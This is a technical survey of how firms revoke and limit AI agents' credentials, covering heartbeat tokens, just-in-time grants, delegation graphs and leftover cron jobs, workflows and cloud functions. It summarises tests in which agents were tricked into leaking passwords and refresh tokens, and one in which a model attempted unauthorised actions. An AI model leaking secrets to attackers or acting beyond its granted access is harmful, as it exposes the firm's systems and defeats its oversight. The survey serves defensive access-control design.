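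In one test, five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini kept making tool calls after Deochake killed their parent agent. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he measured and could have continued until the one-hour tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then none. A chart in the paper shows zero calls for the heartbeat system because it omits those 48. The sub-agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so the recommended 40-second limit would allow 160 calls, compared with 7,200 in the half-hour left on average on a one-hour token.

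The 40-second limit depends on accurate clocks. If the database's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit grows to 70 seconds, and if the clock is fast, the database rejects valid heartbeats. The parent's signing key also has to stay in secure hardware, since anyone who copies it can forge heartbeats.

Lost messages can cut off legitimate sub-agents. Deochake simulated a network that dropped 10% of heartbeats and found that databases wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but real losses tend to happen close together. An interruption of more than 40 seconds between the billing agent and its sub-agents would stop all the sub-agents. The parent can hand out heartbeats in advance to cover an interruption, but those also remain usable after the parent stops.

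Because the heartbeats control access, Deochake gives the OAuth token itself a long lifetime, such as 24 hours. This seems risky, since a database that doesn't support heartbeats would probably ignore the extra fields and accept the token until it expires. It would be safer to keep the token's own lifetime short as well.

Heartbeats also continue as long as the parent runs, even after its task is finished. If nobody stops the billing agent when its mandate ends, the sub-agent keeps its access too. Deochake assumes that some other system or person decides when to stop the parent.

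### Access for a single step

Under just-in-time access, an agent gets a permission when a step needs it and loses the permission when the step ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that does this for coding agents. PORTICO sits between the agent and its tools and follows a contract that someone writes before the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each requested permission.

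In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to the file `src/api.py` and then has to make a matching change in `src/serialization.py`:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for access to the second file. The contract allows this, whereas PORTICO would refuse a request for the project's packaging notes.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for this file, the permitted operations and this particular grant. It offers them to the agent for the next step, and nothing has happened to the file yet.
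3. **Invoke.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles, and PORTICO checks the relevant handle each time.
4. **Close.** PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's options. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

A grant closes only on a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or an instruction from an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished, PORTICO logs the statement but doesn't act on it. The agent also can't extend or reopen a grant by arguing for it.

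Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that makes the same grants at the same points but never closes them. Agents completed the task in all ten runs under both. When they tried to reread the file after the point where PORTICO closes the grant, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparator allowed all ten. In a separate audit of six cases, a script used an old handle to attempt a forbidden write. The comparator executed all six writes and PORTICO executed none. The result was the same in six further cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, covering file writes, version control changes and network calls.

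These samples are small, and the results were almost certain in advance because the comparator accepts old handles by design. Santos-Grueiro describes the six-case audit as a check that the protocol works as specified. The tests are good evidence that it does, but they don't measure how often agents misuse permissions they no longer need.

PORTICO also requires every call to pass through it, so it can't stop an agent that opens its own network connection. It needs a correct catalogue of what each tool can affect, and closing events that the agent can't fake. The tested version processes one request at a time. A version that processes several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each action takes effect.

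Closing grants prevented some legitimate work. In one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. In supplementary tests on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask again. Agents still completed far more runs under PORTICO than with only their starting permissions, which let them complete 21% of the first set.

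Just-in-time access suits permissions that an agent needs once and could use to do lasting damage. On day 6, the billing agent needs permission to schedule a job. The firm can grant it then and revoke it as soon as the database confirms that the job exists. The agent would have the permission for perhaps a minute instead of ten days, although the job continues. The grant should also have an expiry time, in case the confirmation never arrives.

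### Tokens tied to a key

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but tying the token to a key can make it useless to a thief from the start. In one method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent generates a private key that it never shares, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With each request, the agent signs a short statement of the request's method, address and time. The database accepts the token only if the signature comes from the agent's private key.

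Mutual TLS does this with certificates. The agent and the database each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection, and the database checks that the token is bound to the agent's certificate. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes this as the default for agents running on the service, so a token copied from an agent's container won't work elsewhere.

The private key can leak too. *Agent Authenticator* keeps it in secure hardware, but many systems keep it in software and replace it often. Frequent replacement limits the damage from a leaked key, according to a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft adds that the IETF's own architecture for workload credentials doesn't specify how long such a key should last.

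Key-bound tokens protect against someone else using the agent's credentials, but they don't stop the agent itself from signing a harmful request. An agent whose mandate ends early also keeps its key, so its token still works for an average of T/2 afterward, where T is the token's lifetime. A firm with key-bound tokens can worry less about theft when it chooses T, but it still has reason to keep T short because mandates can end early.

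### Keeping the secret from the agent

An agent may also disclose its credentials without anyone breaking in. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe tests that the identity company Okta carried out on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on different models:

- A form on a mock pie shop's website asked for an e-mail address. An agent running dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual safeguards, entered its entire credential store, including a password, an API key and a GitHub token.
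- An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took instructions through a Telegram account that an attacker had supposedly taken over. It agreed to show a refresh token in a terminal window, because posting the token in the chat would be unsafe. The attacker then reset the agent so that it lost the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot, with the token visible, in the chat.
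- In another test, an agent supplied the refresh token for a test Gmail account as soon as someone asked. It then warned that this was a security risk and that the user should revoke the token.

Losing a refresh token is especially harmful because a thief may be able to use it to get new access tokens, however short T is. Google also requires the client's ID and secret, but an agent with access to the whole computer might disclose those too.

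Kirk and Daly describe individual cases without giving failure rates, and Okta sells products for controlling agents' access. A careful firm probably wouldn't choose the model in the first case, and Claude models often recognised and refused risky requests. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on how often agents fail, because, as Kirk and Daly write, agents "can't expose secrets they were never given".

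A credential broker can let an agent use a service without holding the credential. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the credential, calls the service and returns the result. Google Cloud offers an auth manager that stores API keys, OAuth secrets and users' delegated tokens for its agents. The broker that Artis proposes instead gives the agent a token, and relies on a short lifetime and a private key to limit the damage if the agent discloses the token.

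An agent can still misuse any service that the broker will call for it. But the firm can end that access by setting the broker to refuse the agent's requests, without finding out where the agent may have copied the secret. The drawback is that every agent depends on the broker, and an attacker who takes over the broker gets all the secrets it stores.

### Jobs that outlast their tokens

Access sometimes expires before an agent finishes legitimate work. Suppose the billing agent needs three hours to copy an archive. AWS limits a session to one hour when a program uses one role to obtain another, and a request for more time fails even if the second role normally allows 12 hours. The agent would have to renew its access at least twice, and a failed renewal could leave the archive only partly copied.

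If one renewal in 10,000 fails, as assumed earlier, a ten-day mandate with five-minute tokens has about a 25% chance of at least one interruption. With one-hour tokens, the chance is about 2.4%.

Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the authorization server. If tokens last T minutes and their ages are evenly spread, an outage of d minutes cuts off about d/T of the agents, or all of them once d reaches T. A ten-minute outage would stop every agent with five-minute tokens but only about one in six with one-hour tokens.

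Agents can handle most brief failures by retrying and by renewing tokens early. An agent that renews its one-hour tokens after 30 minutes can work through any outage shorter than half an hour. However, if the agent's mandate ends early, it then keeps access for 45 minutes on average instead of 30.

For longer jobs, the agent should save its progress so that it can resume after losing access. Some jobs can't be resumed partway, such as a single large upload to a service that accepts only complete files. For such a job, the firm can issue a separate token with a long lifetime but very narrow permissions. The archive job might get four hours to read one collection and write to another, while the agent's other tokens still last 15 minutes. Google Cloud requires an organisation to list each service account that may have tokens lasting more than an hour, which gives the firm a record of these exceptions.

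## Revoking access early, including access passed to other agents

The four-hour token for the archive job is reasonable while the project continues. But suppose the head of billing cancels the project on day 8, ten minutes after the job starts. The token is valid for another three hours and fifty minutes, so the firm has to revoke it and decide what happens to the access that the billing agent passed to its sub-agent.

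### How a client revokes a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a revocation endpoint, which is an address at the authorization server where a client can cancel its own tokens. The billing agent's software would cancel its refresh token as follows:

1. The software sends the refresh token to the endpoint and authenticates itself.
2. The server confirms that it issued this token to this client. If it didn't, it refuses the request.
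3. The server marks the token as invalid. If the server runs on several machines, some may learn of the change later than others.
4. The server cancels related tokens. If it supports revoking access tokens, it should cancel every access token based on the same approval.
5. The server replies with status code 200. If it replies with 503 instead, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

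The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a client revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use it to get a new access token within seconds. Revoking the refresh token is therefore safer.

A 200 reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the token was revoked, because the server sends the same reply when it doesn't recognise the token. A cleanup script that cut off the last character of every token would report success each time. Anyone checking a cleanup script should look up the tokens at the authorization server after it runs, and should also revoke a test token and see whether the databases refuse it.

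The revocation endpoint suits an agent that revokes its own tokens when it finishes its work. It is less useful when an agent has crashed or is misbehaving, because only the client that received a token can revoke it there. An administrator then has to cancel the agent's grant directly at the authorization server, which the standard allows at any time.

### Why a revoked token may still work

Revoking a token changes a record at the authorization server, but a database that validates signed tokens by itself never checks that record. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that there was no standard way of notifying the database that a token had been revoked.

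*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) lets the database check a token by sending it to the authorization server. The server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether this database may accept it. It then replies that the token is active or inactive, and should not give a reason if the token is inactive.

If the billing agent makes four calls a second, checking each one takes 345,600 lookups a day. Caching each answer for 60 seconds reduces this to 1,440, but a revoked token can then work for up to another minute, which is enough for 240 calls. When the authorization server is unreachable, the database can refuse every call, which stops legitimate work, or accept them all, which makes revocation ineffective during the outage.

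The firm can use different settings for different actions. It can do a fresh lookup before every account creation, which adds almost no overhead because agents rarely create accounts, and use cached results for reads.

The authorization server can also notify the database. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) defines how one system sends security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed token claim, such as a reduced role. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents.

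An event for a revoked session identifies the session directly or describes it by properties such as the user and device. The description has to be specific, because if the event identifies only the head of billing, a database could reasonably end all her sessions, including the one she is using to try to fix the problem. The event can also include the revocation time, which lets an auditor measure how long the database took to respond.

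CAEP events only help if the database acts on them. A database that validates tokens locally has to keep a list of revoked tokens and check it on every call, although it can remove tokens from the list once they expire. A product can comply with the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) without supporting every use case the profile describes, so a buyer should ask specifically about revoked sessions.

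AWS leaves the credentials alone and changes the permissions behind them. When an administrator revokes a role's active sessions, AWS adds a rule like this to the role:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-08T14:00:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS evaluates the rule on each request and refuses any session that began before 14:00 on day 8. Nobody has to find the individual tokens, which is helpful when an agent may have copied them. There are four things to watch for:

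- The rule ends every session that uses the role. If the billing agent shares the role with other programs, they also lose access until they start new sessions.
- The agent can start a new session too. The administrator should first remove its right to assume the role and then set the cut-off time. In the opposite order, the agent may get a new session in between.
- Permanent access keys have no issue time, so the rule doesn't affect them. If the agent created a user with such a key, the key still works.
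- If the agent used its session to assume a second role, the second role's policies govern that new session. The administrator has to revoke it separately.

A gateway is another option if every call can go through one place. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a gateway to apply revocations immediately at all its endpoints and to log each resulting refusal. The design assumes agents can't reach the databases any other way.

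| Method | How long a revoked token still works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local check only | Until it expires | None beyond the check itself |
| Lookup on every call | Almost no time | One lookup per call, and dependence on the authorization server |
| Lookup remembered for 60 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | One lookup per token per minute |
| Pushed event | Usually seconds, but until expiry if the event never arrives | Every service needs software to receive events and apply them |
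| AWS cut-off time | Until the new rule reaches AWS's servers | Other programs that use the role lose their sessions |
| Gateway | Almost no time | Every call has to pass through it |

Pushed events are probably the best general choice for a firm with many services, as long as tokens still expire soon enough to limit the damage from a lost event.

### Revoking what an agent passed on

Databases had to deal with passed-on access long before AI agents, because SQL, the standard database language, lets users grant their permissions to others:

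```sql
-- run by head_of_billing
GRANT SELECT ON reports TO billing_agent WITH GRANT OPTION;

-- run by billing_agent
GRANT SELECT ON reports TO report_checker;

-- run by head_of_billing
REVOKE SELECT ON reports FROM billing_agent CASCADE;
```

`SELECT` is permission to read, and `WITH GRANT OPTION` lets the billing agent give that permission to others. `CASCADE` in the last command removes the sub-agent's permission as well. If the head of billing writes `RESTRICT` instead, the database rejects the command because the sub-agent's permission depends on the one she wants to remove. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, uses `RESTRICT` by default.

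`RESTRICT` is worth trying first in routine cleanup, because an error shows that the agent has passed its access on. `CASCADE` is better in an emergency, when there is no time to examine the dependent permissions.

The database also records who granted each permission. If the head of audit separately granted `report_checker` the same permission, the sub-agent can still read the reports after the billing agent loses its permission.

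Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations: A Classification*, describe the possible behaviours with three independent choices, which give eight kinds of revocation:

- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only the billing agent. The sub-agent keeps its access as if the head of billing had granted it directly. A global revocation continues down the chain.
- **Dominance.** A weak revocation leaves permissions from other grantors in place. A strong one also removes permissions from grantors whose own authority came from the person revoking.
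- **Resilience.** Deleting a permission lets somebody grant it again later. Adding a prohibition is more resilient, because the prohibition overrides new grants until somebody removes it.

SQL's `CASCADE` is global and weak, and it deletes permissions without adding a prohibition, which suits a mandate that ends normally. If the firm is only replacing the billing agent with a newer version, a local revocation lets the sub-agent keep working. If the firm suspects that someone has taken over the billing agent, it probably wants a global, strong revocation with a prohibition, because a compromised agent may persuade other agents to grant the access again.

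### A cascade in HashiCorp Vault

HashiCorp Vault is a program that stores secrets and issues temporary credentials. It keeps its tokens in a tree, and revoking a token also revokes the tokens below it. The billing agent could use it as follows:

1. The billing agent logs in to Vault and receives a token.
2. It uses this token to create a child token for the sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent uses the child token to request a database login. Vault creates a temporary account in the database and records a lease for it under the child token.
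4. An administrator revokes the billing agent's token. Vault then revokes the child token and the lease.
5. To end the lease, Vault connects to the database and deletes the temporary account.

The last step makes Vault more useful than ordinary token revocation because it removes an account in another system. However, Vault can only delete accounts it created. If the billing agent used `database.admin` to create a service account directly in the database, Vault has no lease for that account, so the account remains.

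The cascade can also miss tokens in Vault itself. A caller with sufficient privileges can create an orphan token, which has no parent and so isn't revoked along with its creator's token. An administrator can also revoke a token without revoking its children, which then become orphans. A firm that relies on the cascade should deny agents permission to do either.

Deletion can fail if the database is offline. Vault tries again, but after repeated failures it marks the lease as irrevocable and leaves it for an administrator. So after revoking a token, the firm should check for irrevocable leases, because each may mean an account still works.

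A Vault token has at most one parent. That is simple, but it doesn't match an agent that works for two people.

### A sub-agent with two mandates

Suppose the report-checker works for both the billing agent and an audit agent. The billing agent gave it read access to the old and new databases. The audit agent gave it read access to the new database and the payments ledger. The billing mandate ends early, on day 8, while the audit continues until day 20.

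The sub-agent has 800 checks left to do. The audit needs 500 of them. The other 300 belong to the cancelled billing project: 260 compare reports in the two databases, and 40 only confirm that totals in the new database add up. The firm has four options:

| What the firm does on day 8 | Audit checks that can continue | Billing checks that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revokes everything below the billing mandate, including all the sub-agent's access | 0 of 500 | 0 of 300 |
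| Leaves the sub-agent alone | 500 | 300 |
| Removes only permissions that depended on the billing mandate | 500 | 40 |
| Stops the billing copy, having run a separate copy for each mandate from the start | 500 | 0 |

The first option stops the audit unnecessarily. The second lets the sub-agent read the old database for another 12 days, although nobody with current authority wants it to.

The third option removes access to the old database, so the 260 comparisons fail. The 40 remaining billing checks can still run, because they need only the new database, which the sub-agent can read for the audit. The database can't distinguish these checks from audit work because the requests look the same, so someone also has to tell the sub-agent to drop the billing tasks.

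Separate copies of the sub-agent avoid this problem because each has one mandate and its own token, so a simple cascade like Vault's gives the right result. Running a second copy is usually cheap, and I expect most firms to prefer it when they control the software. It isn't always possible, for instance when another company runs the shared agent as a service.

### VERA

For agents that really are shared, *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines exactly who should lose access when somebody withdraws a delegation. It represents delegations as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow to each agent it authorises. The graph starts from trusted roots, which here are the heads of billing and audit. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

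Let G be the graph, e the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) the set of agents with such a path. The agents that lose authority are

```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

where the backslash means "except those in". An agent therefore loses authority only if every path to it used e.

In the example, the delegation from the head of billing to the billing agent is withdrawn, and the firm applies the rule to each permission separately. The sub-agent loses access to the old database because its only path to that access goes through the billing agent. It keeps access to the new database because a path through the audit agent remains. This is the third option in the table.

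The rule also covers agents in other organisations. If the sub-agent had let an outside company's scanning agent read the old database, that agent would lose access too. It would keep its access if the cascade were limited to the firm's own systems.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, with 20 repeats of each. Thirteen of the 25 included an agent with more than one parent, and eight shared an agent between organisations. They then calculated what would happen in 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

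| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the intended result |
|---|---|
| VERA | 100% |
| Cascade limited to one organisation | 49.0% |
| Cascade to everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% |

In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid path. In all 320 cases, VERA preserved the agent's access, while the full cascade removed it.

VERA gets a perfect score by definition, because the "intended result" is whatever its rule gives. The simpler methods' scores are informative, but they depend on the workflows that Liu and colleagues chose. The repeats mostly show that the software gives consistent results, so the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 500.

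They also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 graphs, of which 31 had a point with several parents. This suggests that sharing is common. But the graphs show the order in which a program's steps run, and a step doesn't necessarily pass authority to the next one.

Another company may not trust the firm's claim about who lost access, so VERA provides a signed proof. The proof contains a valid path for each agent that keeps access and, for each agent that loses it, a complete list of the delegations the agent had accepted, signed by the agent's operator. Without that list, the firm could leave out a surviving delegation and make a valid agent look disconnected. In the tests, VERA rejected all 260 proofs with such omissions. Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took about 0.46 seconds, but a service does this only when it receives a revocation, not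 on every call.

When several revocations happen at once, software can miss agents that should lose access. Suppose the audit ends on the same afternoon as the billing project. If the firm's software checks each revocation separately against the original graph, it preserves the sub-agent's access to the new database both times, because the other delegation path is still there. The sub-agent then keeps access that nobody authorises any more. In random graphs, this mistake missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The software can avoid it by removing both delegations before calculating who keeps access, or by updating the graph after each revocation.

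VERA has two other limits. It assumes that one valid path is enough, so it doesn't suit a permission that needs approval from both finance and legal. It also doesn't deliver revocations to the services that need them. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the calls an agent can make in the meantime, which is its call rate multiplied by the sum of the token lifetime and the delivery delay. At four calls a second, with five-minute tokens and a ten-second delay, that is

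```
4 × (300 + 10) = 1,240 calls
```

### What the firm has to record

None of this works if the firm stores only a list of current permissions. Such a list might show that the report-checker can read the new database, but not whether that access came from billing, audit or both. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that two histories can produce the same current permissions and still require opposite decisions after the same revocation.

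The proof uses a chain in which a root authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on. Adding a direct delegation that skips part of the chain, such as one from agent 1 to agent 5, doesn't change anyone's current access, because agent 5 already had access through agents 2, 3 and 4. But if agent 4 later loses its access, agent 5 keeps its own because of the direct delegation.

With N agents, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts of this kind, and each may or may not exist. For 10 agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts and therefore 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different histories that look identical today. To decide correctly after every possible revocation, a system must be able to distinguish all of these histories.

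Delegation records take little storage. Under the paper's rules, one yes-or-no entry for each possible delegation is enough, or N² entries per permission for N agents. For 100 agents and four permissions, that is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Real records also need names, dates and expiry times, but they would still be small. The firm mainly has to avoid discarding this information, for example by replacing old delegation records with a summary of who has access now.

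The firm also has to decide what happens to delegations from an agent that loses its authority. Choi and colleagues consider a persistent rule, which keeps the delegations on record and reactivates them if the agent regains its authority, and a cascading rule, which deletes them. If the firm suspends the billing agent on day 8 and reinstates it on day 9, the sub-agent gets its access back automatically under the persistent rule but needs a new delegation under the cascading one. The cascading rule seems safer because somebody has to decide whether the sub-agent still needs the access.

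Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can themselves keep track of delegations. They created pairs of cases with the same current permissions and later revocation, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, but none when it had a 256-token extract. The second result was inevitable because the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical. That result shows how a summary can remove the one fact that matters, but it is not evidence about the model's reasoning.

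A harder test required two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, to maintain their own notes as delegations and revocations arrived. They then had to decide whether a request was still authorised:

| Information available | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of delegations | 94 of 96 pairs | 88 of 96 pairs |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own notes | 57 | 61 |

The exact record always fitted within the size limit for the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. Some notes were wrong or incomplete. Gemma, for example, sometimes kept a delegation but left out the earlier one it depended on. In other cases the notes contained enough information to pass the tests, but the model still answered incorrectly. The tests used artificial cases and few models, and newer models may well do better. Even so, a firm has little reason to rely on an agent's memory when ordinary software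 can keep an exact record.

In a final test, Choi and colleagues put a gate between Qwen and the actions it proposed. The gate checked each proposal against a trusted record of delegations. Qwen still attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases with the gate, the same number as in a separate set of 128 without it. The gate blocked all eight, whereas all eight took effect in the set without it.

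The gate needs an up-to-date record, and it can't block actions that have already passed it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats work that a system accepted before the revocation as a separate problem, which remains even when VERA or ResidualAuth has correctly determined who keeps access.

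## What keeps running after access is revoked

The billing agent's nightly export starts afresh at 02:00 every night, so it isn't unfinished work that a system accepted before the revocation. Whether it succeeds depends on what the databases check at that moment. For the export, as for everything else the agent created, the firm has to ask whether it relies on the agent's authority each time it acts or has authority of its own.

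When the firm revokes the authority of a job's creator, the job fails if it depends on that authority but keeps running if it has its own. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains that by the time the firm revokes a token, the agent may already have used it to create another token or set up a lasting job. Stopping all the agent's processes doesn't remove its scheduled jobs, which need no running process until they are due to start.

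To do anything, such a job needs both a trigger and valid authority:

```
can act = (trigger still fires) AND (authority still valid)
```

Revoking access doesn't remove the trigger that starts a job. A nightly export that loses its access will fail each time it runs, but it would start working again if somebody restored the account or gave the job a new credential. The firm therefore has to delete the job as well.

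### Processes and cron jobs on Linux

Linux gives each process a user ID when it starts and checks that ID whenever the process opens a file. It doesn't check whether the user can still log in, so if the firm locks the agent's account, the agent's running processes keep their access to files.

Logging the agent out may not stop its processes either. On Debian, a common version of Linux, a setting called `KillUserProcesses` decides whether the system kills a user's processes at logout, and Debian's manual gives the default as "no". According to the blog post *Systemd Linger* (2026), killing processes at logout was controversial because it initially also killed the tools people use to keep long jobs running after they disconnect. An administrator can turn the setting on for the agent's account alone, but a separate setting called lingering can still let the agent run processes outside any login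 session.

The `userdel` command, which deletes an account, "will not allow you to remove an account if there are running processes" that belong to it, according to its manual page, *userdel(8)*. The administrator has to kill those processes first, or lock the account and delete it later. The `-f` option skips this check, so a cleanup script that uses it can delete the account while the agent's processes keep running under a numeric user ID that no longer has a username.

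Cron, the standard Linux scheduler, reads each user's jobs from a file called a crontab. According to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013), it looks for crontabs "named after accounts in /etc/passwd", the system's list of local accounts. A job in the agent's own crontab therefore depends on the agent's account, but the crontab can outlast the account. An administrator can configure `userdel`, which deletes accounts, to run a command that removes the user's scheduled jobs, but `userdel` ignores whether that command succeeds.

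A deleted user's leftover crontab may become active again if someone creates a new account with the same name. One participant in Red Hat Bugzilla's *Adoptions at the crontab orphanage needed* reported this, but another followed the same steps and the jobs didn't run. They tested old software, so neither result is strong evidence about current systems, but deleting the file prevents the problem.

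Accounts in a central directory can also cause a delay. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug-tracking site, noted in 2011 that cron could keep trying to run a deleted user's jobs until it reloaded its list, but expected the login check to block each attempt.

None of this applies to system jobs in `/etc/cron.d`, where each entry names the user it runs as. If the agent had administrator rights and added a job there that runs as `root`, the job doesn't depend on the agent's account. Deleting the account also leaves behind any files outside its home directory. These files keep the old user number, so a later account that is given that number will own them.

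### Scheduled workflows and automation flows

GitHub, a service that hosts code, can run a workflow (a file of commands stored with the code) at set times. It associates each schedule with a user account, called the actor. In companies that manage their members' accounts centrally, the schedule runs only if the actor's account is "currently active (i.e. not suspended or deleted)", according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. Removing the actor from the organisation doesn't stop the schedule. In companies without central management, GitHub also checks the account's status, not its membership.

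Removing the billing agent from the list of members may not stop its schedules, though an administrator could easily assume that it does. It may once have stopped them. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise* (2024), a customer cited GitHub's documentation of the time as saying that a schedule stops when the person who last set it leaves the organisation. Either the behaviour has changed or GitHub has corrected its description, so it would be sensible to test this with a harmless workflow before relying on it.

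The actor can also change by accident. Somebody who changes a repository's default branch, the main version of its code, becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. If a colleague does this on day 9, deleting the agent's account on day 10 won't stop a schedule the agent created. Disabling the workflow or removing its file from the default branch is more reliable, because GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from that branch. GitHub also disables schedules after 60 days without activity, but only in public repositories.

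The agent's workflows can also be hard to find. If the agent pushed its changes with a deploy key, which belongs to a repository rather than a user, GitHub lists the resulting workflow runs under the administrator who approved the key.

Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, ties authority to individual connections, each of which logs in as some account. A flow that copies invoices from a mailbox into a spreadsheet might use one connection for the mailbox and another for the spreadsheet. Microsoft calls a flow orphaned when it has no valid owner left. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* states that such flows "can fail if they use connections tied to that user account". An older edition, *How to manage orphan flows when the owner leaves the organization*, explains that they fail because the departed owner's identity is no longer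 valid.

A flow that uses a colleague's or a service account's connections can therefore keep running without an owner. A flow that mixes connections from different accounts might read the invoices and then fail to write them.

Microsoft's example script for listing orphaned flows leaves out any flow with an owner or co-owner who still exists in the company's directory. A disabled account still exists there, so the script will miss an agent's flows if the firm has suspended the agent's account but not deleted it. The script also uses a software module that Microsoft promised to keep working only until 30 March 2025. Microsoft's search by creator is more useful for closing a mandate because it doesn't depend on whether the owner is still valid.

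### Cloud functions and servers with their own role

AWS Lambda runs a small program, called a function, whenever an event or timer triggers it. The function gets its permissions from an execution role. "Lambda automatically assumes your execution role when you invoke your function," according to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*. The role has to trust the Lambda service, but it doesn't have to trust the person or agent that created the function.

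An AWS function can keep its access after its creator has lost all of theirs, because its permissions come from its role. This separation can surprise even an account's owner. In *Denied Access to logs:CreateLogStream action as Root User*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user with full control of an account found that their function couldn't create a log stream, although similar code worked on their own computer. The accepted answer explained that a function has only its role's permissions, whatever the user's own may be.

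In an AWS forward access session, a service uses the permissions of whoever called it, while with a service role it uses a role of its own. AWS lists Lambda as supporting service roles but not forward access sessions. Much like a function, a virtual server with a role attached lets its programs keep obtaining credentials for that role while the server runs.

Deleting the agent's AWS user doesn't remove any of this. AWS's *Remove or deactivate an IAM user* lists what the web console deletes along with a user, including the password, group memberships and policies embedded in the user. The list doesn't include functions, servers, roles or other users. An answer to another forum question, *Deleting User*, explains that deleting a user doesn't undo what the user did.

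Deleting an AWS user with a script may fail. The console detaches most things automatically, but someone using the command line has to remove keys, policies and memberships individually. If anything remains attached, AWS returns a `DeleteConflict` error and keeps the user. A script that ignores the error may leave a working access key behind.

The firm also can't rely on AWS's session cut-off, because Lambda can start a new session afterwards. To stop the function, the firm has to delete it, remove its trigger, or remove its role's permissions.

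### Accounts, keys and access passed outside the firm

A service account that the agent created has its own authority by design. When a program presents the account's key, the service identifies the account and doesn't need to check who created it. "By default, service account keys never expire," according to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, although an organisation can set a policy that makes them expire. An account can have up to ten keys, so deleting the one the export uses may leave nine others. Google keeps only the public half of each key. The firm can make a key useless by deleting it at Google, but it has no way to find every copy of the private half.

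The new account may have created others. After listing the accounts the agent created, the firm has to list what each of those accounts created, and continue until a search finds nothing new.

An agent can also give access to an outside application. Suppose the billing agent, working in the head of billing's browser, approved a charting tool that reads the reports. The tool is a separate OAuth client with its own grant and perhaps its own refresh token, so revoking the billing agent's tokens doesn't end the tool's access. Ending the agent's permission to act for the head of billing probably won't either, because the authorization server recorded the approval as hers. She or an administrator has to withdraw the tool's access directly.

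A webhook normally depends on the system that sends it, here the new database, and not on the agent. Some platforms may tie a webhook to the user who created it, but an administrator should assume that it continues until a test shows otherwise. If the receiving system authenticates calls with a shared secret, the firm should change that secret too, because an agent that set up the webhook may know it and could send false alerts.

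A link that opens a document for anyone is in effect a bearer token, and it works until somebody disables it, it expires, or the document is deleted. A link restricted to named people depends on their accounts.

Published software is the hardest to take back. If the agent released a package, other people run it on their own computers with their own permissions. The firm can revoke the credential for publishing new versions and ask the package registry to withdraw the old ones, but installed copies keep running.

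| Thing the agent created | Whose authority it uses | What happens on revocation | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux process | Its own user number, fixed when it started | It continues after a locked login and, by default on Debian, after logout | Kill it before deleting the account |
| Job in the agent's crontab | The agent's account | It should stop once the account is gone, but the file may remain | Delete the crontab |
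| Job in `/etc/cron.d` | The user named in the file | It continues unless it names the agent's account | Find the entry and delete it |
| Scheduled GitHub workflow | The repository's token and secrets, if the actor's account is active | It continues if the agent merely leaves the organisation | Disable the workflow or remove its file |
| Power Automate flow | The accounts behind its connections | Steps that use the agent's account can fail, while others continue | Delete the flow, or replace its owner and connections |
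| Cloud function or server | Its own role | It continues | Remove the trigger and delete the function or server, then any role that nothing else uses |
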